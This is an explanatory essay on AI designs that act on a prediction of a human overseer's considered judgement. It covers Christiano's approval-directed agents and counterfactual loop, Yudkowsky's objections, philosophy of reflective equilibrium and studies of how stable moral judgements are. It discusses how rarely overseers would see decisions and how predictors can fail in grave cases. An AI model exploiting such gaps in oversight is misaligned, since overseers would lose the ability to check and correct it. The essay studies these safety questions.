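# Predicting a Human Overseer's Considered Judgements

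## The task of predicting an overseer's answer

In some proposed designs for safe AI, the system estimates what a particular human would say about an action after thinking it through, and acts on that estimate instead of asking. The human whose judgement should guide the system is the *overseer*, and the part of the system that makes the estimate is the *predictor*. The predictor estimates the overseer's *considered judgement*, roughly the answer the overseer would give with ample time, information and reflection. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), developed the idea in a series of essays in the mid-2010s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the prediction would be good enough.

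### Why predict instead of asking

Asking the overseer is simpler than predicting the answer, and it avoids errors about what the overseer would have said, but it is slow and expensive. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital (a website for explanation and debate, much of it about AI alignment), Christiano pointed out that a person may need minutes or hours to reach a conclusion that a machine reaches in seconds. Someone who oversees many machines at once also has to spend time learning what each was doing. A system that predicts the overseer's answer doesn't have to wait for it, so one person can oversee many more machines. The system can also predict what the overseer would conclude after a whole afternoon on the question. Christiano therefore thought a predicted human might do better than a real one, especially where the real one would have to decide fast or under emotional pressure.

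The number of questions a human would have to answer grows steeply as systems do more. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), estimates that a powerful system of this type would need billions or trillions of evaluations of candidate plans, far more than any human staff could provide, since even one person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second. A "learned substitute" therefore has to evaluate plans in the person's place, and Byrnes asks what happens when its judgements differ from the person's. In the discussion attached to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano gave another reason to expect trouble. Making one decision well may require consulting other AI systems, each of which has its own questions for a human. If every question raises ten more, there are 100,000 questions five levels down.

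Overseers have limited attention as well as limited time. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "limited attention and throughput" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding tool and suggests that manual review can become habitual. The 97% figure is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too.

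The approach still relies on a person because nobody knows how to write down all the goals. Christiano gives the example of a program that buys any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow than today. This rule fails if someone freezes the asset, or if the purchase is unethical, illegal or politically disastrous. An overseer would have objected in each case, and a system that can predict the objection does not need a rule for it.

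### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's fullest version of the idea is the *approval-directed agent*. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay he first posted in 2014, an artificial agent called Arthur works for a human called Hugh. For each available action a, Arthur estimates the rating r(a), from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest *predicted approval*, E[r(a) | D], where D is everything Arthur has observed. If Hugh would rate an action 0.9 with probability 0.7, and 0 otherwise, its predicted approval is 0.63, so Arthur would instead choose an action that Hugh would certainly rate 0.65.

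In Christiano's proposal, Hugh doesn't actually rate anything on most occasions. "At length" means something like a few hours in the simplest version, but the imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can rate decisions that are far too small and numerous for a real supervisor. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh might rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, as well as the final move.

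Arthur looks for chess moves that Hugh would rate highly after thought, whereas an ordinary goal-directed chess program looks for moves that win. Arthur may therefore miss a winning move whose purpose Hugh could never see. The same restriction provides the safety, because Arthur has no aim of its own that it would keep pursuing where Hugh would object. Both the quality of Arthur's play and the safety of the arrangement depend on the estimate of r(a).

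### The counterfactual loop

A prediction of what Hugh would say needs a real occasion on which he might say it. Christiano proposed the *counterfactual loop* to provide one. He compared it with three familiar arrangements: full autonomy, a human in the loop who tells the system what to do, and a human on the loop who watches and can override. In the counterfactual loop, the following happens each time the system needs feedback.

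1. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, say 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends the overseer the question with the relevant context. The answer may arrive long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin falls, the predictor estimates what the overseer would eventually say if it came up heads.
4. The system acts on that estimate as if the overseer had really given it.

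The real answers, in other words, mostly don't steer the decisions that prompted them. They serve as data. (In the later discussion of Arbital's task-directed systems, Christiano described a variant that does carry out the real answer on the rare occasions when it asks. At one decision in 100,000 this hardly changes what the system does.)

Tossing a coin replaces the unclear question of what the overseer would have said with an ordinary conditional forecast of what she will reply if the coin lands heads. As long as the predictor cannot foresee the toss, the questions that reach the overseer are also a random sample of all the questions, so the predictor's accuracy on them is a fair guide to its average accuracy on the rest.

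Christiano gave two reasons to keep consulting the overseer at least occasionally. An overseer who is consulted very rarely forgets how to do the job, and a weak predictor needs her answers to learn from. A strong predictor could need fewer answers because it would also use other things it had observed. For example, someone who has heard the overseer say "Please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need to see many examples of dropped boxes to know which plans she will reject.

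Suppose a system makes ten million decisions at a consultation rate of 0.001%. The overseer can expect 100 questions, give or take ten or so. At three hours each, answering them would take 300 hours, or around two months of one person's work. Answering all ten million would take 30 million hours, or about 15,000 working years.

This saves the overseer a great deal of work, but 100 answers are little evidence of the predictor's accuracy. Even if it gets all of them right, its error rate could still be nearly 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean nearly 300,000 wrong predictions in ten million. Suppose also that a wrong prediction would do grave harm in ten of the ten million decisions. The chance that the coin selects any of those ten for the overseer to answer is about one in 10,000. Christiano recommended that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him, even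 when Arthur already knows the answer. Asking the real overseer in such cases, or when the prediction is too uncertain, is called *deferral*. It helps only when the system can identify a case as high-stakes or uncertain.

### The dispute

In the Arbital essay on the loop, Christiano wrote that there was no guarantee of having predictors powerful enough to help oversee the systems people build. But he argued that they would certainly be good enough by the time AI reached a broadly human level, because they "never need to exercise superhuman ability". In the essay on Arthur and Hugh, he added that a sophisticated AI should be good at predicting approval. He thought a system that couldn't do this would probably be well below human level at acting in the world too.

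Yudkowsky's reply came in a debate about "genies", AI systems that carry out limited orders from humans. Christiano proposed adding the counterfactual loop to a genie to make a "pseudo-genie", which mostly follows orders it predicts instead of orders it receives. He claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed as well. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this, but one of his provisos was that people must not behave differently because they never saw the last 99 questions the machine answered for them.

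Yudkowsky did not expect most of the genies worth building to be capable of "knowably reliably accurate predictions at all the most critical junctures". "Knowably" means that the builders must also be able to tell that the predictions are that good. If a genie did have "knowable, reliable, full-coverage prediction" of its orders, he thought the conversion would probably take far less work than building the genie had.

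The two roughly agreed on what a sufficiently accurate predictor would make possible, but disagreed about how accurate it would be and how accurate it has to be. Christiano considered even humans' predictions about each other "complete overkill" for his argument. He thought the errors that matter are unlike any that a sophisticated person would make about another, and that ordinary errors would mostly be harmless. Yudkowsky expected some parts of what humans want to be much easier to learn than others. He would rather build a machine that can make a burrito with few side effects, and that reports any large effects it foresees so that someone can check them, than one that has to work out what people would think of burrito-making in the long run.

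In a separate Arbital exchange, Christiano said it was an empirical question which parts of the learning problem would turn out to be hard. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might not come before the "mission-critical stage". A simple system may look perfect on test problems that resemble its training problems, but such problems don't test the assumption everyone is relying on.

### Three standards of accuracy

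"Superhuman" can mean quite different things here, depending on what a predictor has to match.

Under the *acquaintance standard*, the AI must predict an overseer's answer as accurately as someone who knows the overseer well, such as a spouse or a colleague of twenty years. By definition, some human can already do this for a single overseer. Nobody knows everybody well, so an AI that could do it for any overseer would be superhuman in the number of people it could predict, but not in its accuracy about each one. Christiano once suggested a similar test, in which one records the context of a decision and then sees whether an AI or a human better predicts the result of extended deliberation about it.

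People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again. Their *self-agreement* is how often they do, and a predictor meets the *repeat standard* if it matches the overseer's answer as often as her own second answer would. A predictor can exceed this standard. Suppose that on a close question the overseer approves 80% of the time, independently on each asking. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a predictor that always predicts "approve" is right 80% of the time. It only has to identify which way she leans. A predictor could therefore be superhuman in the sense of predicting her answers better than her friends or her own repeat answers do, without being very impressive.

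Under the *coverage standard*, named after Yudkowsky's "full-coverage prediction", the predictor must be right, for any overseer, on nearly every question where a wrong prediction would do grave harm. High average accuracy is weak evidence of meeting this standard, because it can come from routine questions. In the example of ten million decisions, a predictor that is right 99.9999% of the time makes ten errors, and those could be the ten grave cases. Under this standard, "superhuman" probably does mean beyond human ability. It is doubtful that anyone could meet it for a spouse, or even for themselves, because people can't always say today what they would conclude after a week's thought about something they have never considered.

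Christiano's claim about superhuman ability is most plausible under the acquaintance standard, while Yudkowsky's doubt concerns something close to coverage. Both could be right, and the question would then be which standard a safe system has to meet.

### Is human-level ability enough?

Even under the acquaintance standard, the step from "no superhuman ability" to "human-level AI will do" is weaker than it looks. The argument for it is that the system has to predict a human's thinking, and a human-level system can follow any line of thought that a human can, including the overseer's.

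But a system that thinks a question through in that way arrives at its own answer, which may differ from the overseer's. Two equally capable people with the same facts and the same time to think can disagree about a purchase that is legal and profitable but supports a supplier who treats workers badly, because they weigh the profit and the harm differently. A system can't work out which side the overseer would take through greater ability alone. It needs information about her, which comes from her *past responses* (the questions she has already answered and her answers) and *sense data* (everything else the system observes about her and her surroundings). Without enough of this information, even a very capable system can only guess, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI cannot.

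Christiano touched on a related difficulty when answering the objection that a predictor might adopt a badly mistaken theory of what humans approve of. He observed that such a prediction looks comically bad to a person, and then asked, in the comments on an Arbital essay about this family of agents, how far that is "just because we are humans predicting humans". People can predict one another by asking what they themselves would say, which often works because the other person is similar. A machine could equal people at law and programming and still lack this advantage. In the genie debate, Christiano allowed that an early AI might need human involvement for abilities of this kind, including reasoning about other humans. His inference fails if "broadly human-level" doesn't include skill at predicting people. If it does, the inference holds for the acquaintance standard almost by definition,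 provided the machine also knows as much about the overseer as the acquaintance does.

Limited time also makes the task harder. The predictor may have one second to estimate what the overseer would conclude after several hours, and a spouse with one second to answer has only a hunch. The more help the imagined Hugh gets from computers, assistants and hindsight, the less it helps to know the ordinary Hugh well. Perhaps no acquaintance of his could predict what he would conclude with all of that help.

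## What a considered judgement is and how stable it is

A prediction of the overseer's considered judgement can only be right or wrong if there is a definite answer she would have given. "Ample time, information and reflection" leaves open details such as how long she thinks, what she reads first and who helps her. If those details change her answer, the builders have to specify them before the predictor has a definite target.

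### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes considered judgements as the moral judgements people make when nothing is likely to distort them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* lists three conditions. The person must be able to reach the right decision (for instance, by being reasonably well informed), be in a fit state to do so (not scared or upset), and want to (with nothing to gain or lose by the answer). Someone can meet all three and still be grossly mistaken, so a perfect predictor of an overseer's considered judgements would also reproduce the mistakes the overseer makes when calm and well informed.

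Rawls also set aside judgements that people make with hesitation. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, objected that low confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgement before reflection has begun. Unlike a philosopher building a theory, a system that has to act must do something in doubtful cases too, even if it only defers.

For Rawls, a person starts with these judgements and looks for general principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and she reaches *reflective equilibrium* when the two agree. In the narrow version, she looks only for principles that fit what she already believes, with minor corrections. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she considers every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it, and she may abandon convictions she started with.

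The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives an example of conflicting beliefs. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He thinks it is fine to buy a suit with money that could have saved a distant child. He also sees no moral difference between the two cases. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs. Carlsmith's Giovanni would give up the third, but someone else might give up the second and donate the money. Both would then be consistent, but they would disagree about whether to buy the suit.

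Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up. He also doubted that anyone could finish considering every principle and argument. These problems are tolerable in a method for doing philosophy, but they make wide reflective equilibrium an awkward target for prediction. No overseer has ever answered a question from that state, so her past responses contain no examples of it.

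Expertise may not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems swayed professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of Rawls's method reply that people can learn about such effects and allow for them. They may be right, but one would expect professional philosophers to be better at this than most people.

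### Christiano's fixed point

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano tried to define considered judgement precisely enough for a machine to work with. He imagines receiving a question Q as a computer file and spending a few days on it. He may write programs, run experiments, talk to a friend, or put any question to an oracle, J, which answers immediately. He then writes his answer in a file. R[J] stands for the answers he would write to every possible question with access to J.

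Christiano can consult the oracle J as often as he likes, so R[J], the answers he would reach after a few more days of thought with J's help, should be at least as good as J's answers, and usually better. He calls J his considered judgement if J = R[J], meaning that the extra thought would only lead him back to J's answers.

Chess shows how much this adds to a few days of ordinary thought. To find out whether White can win from some position, Christiano asks J about each position White could move to. If White can win from any of those, White can win from the original. J's answers come from the same procedure one move later, and so on until checkmate, which Christiano can recognise for himself. His considered judgement about chess could therefore be perfect even if he plays badly, and it could be nothing like what a friend would expect him to say.

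At least one J with this property always exists, provided that J may answer at random. Randomness is needed because, for example, a contrary person might ask J the question in front of him and then write the opposite of J's answer. No fixed answer from J can match his. But if J answers "yes" at random half the time, he also writes "yes" half the time, so the probabilities match.

Christiano gets the general result from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set (such as a solid disc) to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Christiano limits each file to a gigabyte, so there are finitely many questions and answers. A randomised J is therefore a very long list of probabilities, one for each answer to each question, and the set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex. R turns one list into another, and does so continuously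 because a person can consult J only a limited number of times in a few days, so a tiny change in J's probabilities only slightly changes the chance that he writes a given answer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one such J. Suppose an overseer asks J three times whether to approve a plan and goes with the majority. If J approves with probability p, she approves with probability 3p² − 2p³. These probabilities are equal when p is 0, ½ or 1. By this definition, "never approve", "toss a coin" and "always approve" therefore all count as her considered judgement, whatever the plan is. Christiano noticed a similar problem in chess. Because positions can repeat, who wins from a position can depend on who wins from that same position, and any answer is then consistent.

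The theorem also doesn't guarantee that J is any good. The contrary person's fixed point, for example, is a coin toss. Christiano's most extreme example is an answer V that works like a virus, because whoever reads V responds to the question at hand by writing V. If J answers everything with V, then so does R[J], and the definition is satisfied. He thought this unlikely, since he can answer some questions without asking J anything. He worried more that someone who searches exhaustively for the most convincing proposal may find one that is extremely persuasive but wrong, and that its effects could spread to related questions.

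Christiano's remedies are slow and careful. Before reading an answer, he can ask whether there is "any reason that looking at this answer would lead me to make a mistake". He can also repeat comparisons in different ways and split the work into smaller questions. But the warnings also come from J, so they may be worthless if J is already corrupt. Christiano compared this to computing on unreliable hardware, which works only if the error correction removes more errors than it adds. He was optimistic that it would, but he didn't prove it. If it doesn't, he would fall back on sets of questions in which every chain of follow-ups ends.

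A separate doubt is whether the overseer is capable enough to benefit from deliberation. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than his first reaction, however many times he could consult it. Christiano hoped that adults are past some threshold, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" If there is no such threshold, a wiser being might think of our considered judgements much as we think of the child's.

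Since nobody has an oracle like this, Christiano proposes using the predictor in its place. In 99% of cases, the system only predicts the person's answer. In the other 1%, it also gives him a practice question, which he answers over a few days with the predictor as J, and it adds the result to a log. If the predictions are perfect, J = R[J] holds automatically, but if they are only very good, the choice of practice questions is crucial. Random strings of text are nearly all meaningless, so a predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every question that makes sense. Christiano would therefore have the predictor generate practice questions that resemble the ones people actually ask J.

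### A few hours or a very long time

The essay on Arthur and Hugh has a more modest target. In it, Christiano worried that "What would I say if I thought for a very long time?" could have a surprising answer, because thinking for that long might change his priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. An AI that acted on that answer would be following someone whose concerns he doesn't share.

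He expected far less trouble from what he would say after a few hours, especially "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". The outcome of a short period is easier to predict, and there is less room for unanticipated lines of thought. He thought builders could still work towards more powerful overseers in small steps, with better assistants helping at each step.

The shorter target can also be tested, which matters a great deal for a predictor. Someone can give the overseer three hours at her desk and compare her answer with the prediction, but nobody can do that for a thousand years of reflection. However, the shorter target includes every mistake she would need more than an afternoon to notice. If she has never questioned some assumption of her profession, three hours on a purchasing decision probably won't make her start.

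Christiano's fixed point is in effect much closer to "a very long time" of thought than to a few days, and it has most of the same risks. The person thinks for only a few days, but he can consult J during that time, and each of J's answers represents another few days of thought with the same help.

### Path dependence

Carlsmith's essay examines idealising subjectivism, the theory that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. The essay doesn't discuss predictors, but his objections apply to a system that acts on an overseer's considered judgement, because that system also takes its instructions from a hypothetical version of a person.

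He points out that two versions of a person could learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences, but in a different order, and arrive at very different values. Ordinary life often works like this. You might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into crypto, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might now find Suzy's opinions ridiculous.

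Some steps on the path are hard to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If her answers about charity depend on whether her idealised self reads it, the predictor can't work out which answer to give by collecting more data about her. Somebody has to decide whether her idealised self should read the novel, and that decision is itself a moral judgement.

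Carlsmith sees difficulties in letting the person settle this herself by saying how she wants to be idealised. Her present views about how to reflect may conflict with one another, and may be as mistaken as the rest of her views. Consulting her idealised views about reflection instead would be circular, because builders would first have to decide how to idealise them. Her endorsement of a process after going through it is a weak test, because almost any process can pass it. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well say that the brainwashing had shown her the truth.

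One reply is that, apart from obvious missteps, people may reach roughly the same judgements whatever they read first. Carlsmith grants that this is possible but has no evidence for it, and nobody has run the experiment over the periods he has in mind.

Carlsmith offers a better reply, which is to tolerate some divergence. His idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but none of the plausible ones wants to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks. This helps a predictor whose main job is to avoid disasters, because it can refuse anything the overseer would reject on every reasonable path of reflection, and defer when those paths lead to different judgements. It helps less with choices that only a transformed overseer could understand. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain wants a world of light bouncing between tiny machines, and can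 only explain that it's "kind of like happiness". The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, and it isn't clear which of them is mistaken.

A commenter on the essay suggested moving in "baby steps", with each improved version of the person approving the next. This is close to Christiano's plan for gradually more powerful overseers. The commenter admitted that the method loses its value soon after it fixes the most obvious problems. Even the early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

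Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as advisers he is free to ignore. If he learned that long reflection would turn him into a villain, he could take that as one more fact about himself and reject the villain's values. An overseer could treat a predicted judgement the same way, but only if she sees it before the system acts, and in a counterfactual loop she usually doesn't.

### Asking the same question twice

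Psychologists can't run experiments on long reflection, but they can check whether people answer a moral question the same way a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names in between so that people would be less likely to remember the stories. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 288 people remained, nearly all from the UK.

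Almost half of the ratings (49%) changed. Many of these changes were small, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from leaning towards the sacrifice to leaning against it or the reverse. The average move across the midpoint was 3.6 points, so most of these changes were more than wavering around the middle. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or away from the midpoint, and about three quarters stayed on the side where they started. The share of answers that reversed ranged from 8% on the most stable dilemma to 20% on the least stable.

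The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, but this doesn't measure how often people gave the same answer twice. If everyone had moved up the scale by exactly one point, the correlation would have been 1 even though every answer had changed.

Moral judgements seem about as unstable on other kinds of moral question as on deliberately difficult dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's result was not unusual compared with earlier research on those other questions, where correlations ranged from 0.44 for one interview about moral reasoning to 0.82 for one part of a questionnaire about general moral principles. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas directly with two such questionnaires and found similar stability in all three.

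Rehren found that the changes weren't easily explained by people thinking about the dilemmas during the week and revising their answers for good reasons. That explanation would have been reassuring, since a considered judgement is supposed to respond to reasons. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, the researchers wrote that they had investigated three possible explanations and found no evidence for any of them.

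Moral judgements can also depend on how the question is asked. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in total, in which the action people judged more moral could change with the method used to elicit the judgement. A predictor would therefore need to know how the overseer will be asked, as well as what the question is about. Most research on wording gives different versions to different groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that this alone can't establish how large the effects are. It also can't show which individuals would change their answers.

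None of these people were in an overseer's position. In the 2022 study they earned a dollar per session for rating imaginary emergencies online, and they had no reason to think about each one for long. Their answers are closer to first reactions than to considered judgements. Longer thought might make the answers more stable, and a later section covers experiments on this. But a predictor will probably learn from many quick responses, which seem fairly noisy on moral questions.

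### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to find a stranger kind of instability. They asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Half rated general moral principles and half rated current controversies, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

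The experimenter then asked each person to read out and explain three of the answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one, even when noticing included saying only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

People who gave more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but they still missed 31% of them when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than the rest. Politically active people were better at spotting reversals on current controversies than on general principles, which suggests that familiarity with an issue helps.

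These people may still have had real opinions. Some may have trusted the form more than their memory, or reasonably assumed that they had misread the statement the first time. But the result is a reason for caution about two kinds of evidence that a predictor might use. An overseer's explanation of a past answer may be made up on the spot. And if the system shows her a faulty record of her past responses, she may defend the error, and her arguments would then seem to confirm the record.

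### Normalised accuracy

If the overseer's own answers vary, even the best predictor will sometimes be wrong. One way to allow for this is to divide the predictor's accuracy by the overseer's self-agreement, which gives its *normalised accuracy*. A predictor that is right 60% of the time about a person who repeats her answers 75% of the time has a normalised accuracy of 0.80. A score of 1 means that the predictor matches her answers as often as she repeats them.

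A predictor can exceed the repeat standard, and so score above 1, by always giving the overseer's usual answer. If she gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, her self-agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The best possible predictor's normalised accuracy is then 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. A predictor that imitated her fully, including giving the other answer 10% of the time, would score exactly 1.

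The highest possible score depends on how consistent she is:

| She gives her usual answer | Self-agreement | Best possible accuracy | Highest normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Self-agreement alone doesn't determine this limit, because two people who both repeat their answers 75% of the time can have different limits. Suppose the first is completely consistent on half of the questions and tosses a coin on the other half. No predictor can be right about her more than 75% of the time, so her limit is 1. The second, on each question, gives her usual answer about 85% of the time. A predictor could therefore be right about her 85% of the time, which makes her limit about 1.14. Researchers would have to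 ask each question more than twice to tell the two apart.

A predictor can also get a high score while predicting poorly. One that is right 52% of the time about the person in the 60% row has a normalised accuracy of 1, although it does barely better than chance. If one of its errors leads to a disaster, the harm is no smaller because the overseer might have contradicted herself too. The score also depends on when she is asked the second time. After ten minutes she may remember her first answer, which raises her self-agreement and lowers the predictor's score. After a year she may have changed her mind for good reasons, which lowers her self-agreement and raises the score.

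Any published score for a language model depends on how the researchers measured self-agreement, if they measured it at all. According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studies that collect people's moral preferences to guide AI systems almost always survey them only once. Self-agreement is even harder to measure for considered judgements, because the overseer would have to spend several hours on a question and later spend several more on the same question without being influenced by her first attempt. She would probably remember her conclusion, and quite possibly the argument that led her to it.

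## How well people predict each other's judgements

A machine is superhuman at predicting an overseer only if it predicts her better than people do, so testing the claim requires a human score. Both scores also need to be compared with a simple guess that ignores the individual. Someone who correctly predicts 90% of a person's yes-or-no answers has shown no special knowledge of her if 95% of people would have said yes to the same questions.

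### Relatives and patients' wishes

When a patient can't make medical decisions, most US states direct doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well surrogates do this by asking patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and separately asking their relatives to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. Patients say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

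Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a 2006 review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between treatment and no treatment. The three researchers also used opinion surveys to write a crude rule that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule is that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios it covered, which were probably easier than the rest, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

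Another review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives similar figures. Median agreement is 71%, and the middle half of the figures fall between 64% and 75%.

High agreement can also hide how little the surrogates know. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted patients' choices about treatment for a stroke. The standard option was tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall, but on every choice they would have done better by always giving the answer that most patients gave:

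| Choice | Surrogates right | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| tPA or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% |

The last row follows from the overall average and the other answers. One needs a survey to know which answer is more common, though most people could guess it for the first choice. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Only five patients would have refused tPA in the first scenario, and the surrogates identified one of them. In the second, 19 patients wanted the procedure, and the surrogates identified two.

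Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed the subject with them, and several studies found doctors less accurate than surrogates. Some smaller studies are exceptions. In one with 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted better than those who hadn't. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know.

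Some of the error may come from surrogates who aren't trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. It also mentions a review that found higher accuracy when researchers told relatives to answer as the patient would. On the other hand, surrogates could be less accurate in real decisions, which involve stress and grief that hypothetical scenarios leave out.

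### Imagining and asking

Couples rarely discuss comas in detail, so relatives might predict each other better on more ordinary questions. In two of the 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), people predicted how far their romantic partner would agree with 21 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. Without special instructions, they predicted the exact answer to an average of 4.89 statements (23%) in one experiment and 4.64 (22%) in the other. Random guessing would get three right on average. Strangers who had only just introduced themselves averaged 3.40.

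Counting only exact matches is a harsh test, since a guess of 5 is nearly right if the answer is 6. The average miss was 1.56 points in one experiment and 1.71 in the other. If a partner's answers were spread evenly over the scale, someone who always guessed the midpoint would also miss by 1.71 on average. The correlations between predicted and actual answers were 0.48 and 0.33 for couples, compared with 0.07 for strangers, so the couples did know something about which statements their partners would favour.

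People did better at predicting how much their partner liked 37 activities, such as playing tennis and visiting family. They predicted about a third of the ratings exactly, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.68. They had presumably seen their partners do many of these things. Some of the success probably needed no knowledge of the partner, since the activities included doing the dishes, which few people enjoy.

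Over 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, instructions to take the other person's perspective made predictions slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is common advice, and when the researchers described some of the experiments to 336 people, about two thirds expected it to improve accuracy.

Asking for a partner's opinions worked much better than imagining their point of view. In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, predicted the other's answers to 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking for their partner's opinions on half or all of the statements. The partners gave these opinions in words, so the predictors still had to guess which number their partner would choose.

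| What the predictor did first | Exact answers out of 20 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 0.50 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 0.39 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 0.66 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 0.65 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.81 |

Random guesses would get just under three right. The people who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. This is partly because the questionnaire's statements were meant to be unrelated, so knowing someone's opinion on one was little help in predicting their opinion on another. An overseer's past responses should be more useful when the questions she answers have more in common.

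### Passing thoughts and lasting traits

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure *empathic accuracy*, how well one person infers what another is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. According to *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, some researchers now prefer the term "inferential accuracy", because people can also use this skill against others, as in poker. Researchers film two people talking. One of them then watches the recording and reports what she was thinking or feeling at particular moments, and the other tries to infer it. Judges compare each inference with the report and give 2 points if the content is essentially the same, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. The score is the percentage of possible points.

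In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men scored an average of 20.33% when inferring their partner's thoughts, about the same as getting one thought in five right and the rest completely wrong. The answers are open-ended, so there is no obvious chance level, but anyone who followed the topic of conversation would probably earn a few points. The low score gives little reason to think that considered judgements are hard to predict. A husband may not know what his wife is thinking halfway through a conversation about moving house and still know that she will refuse to move.

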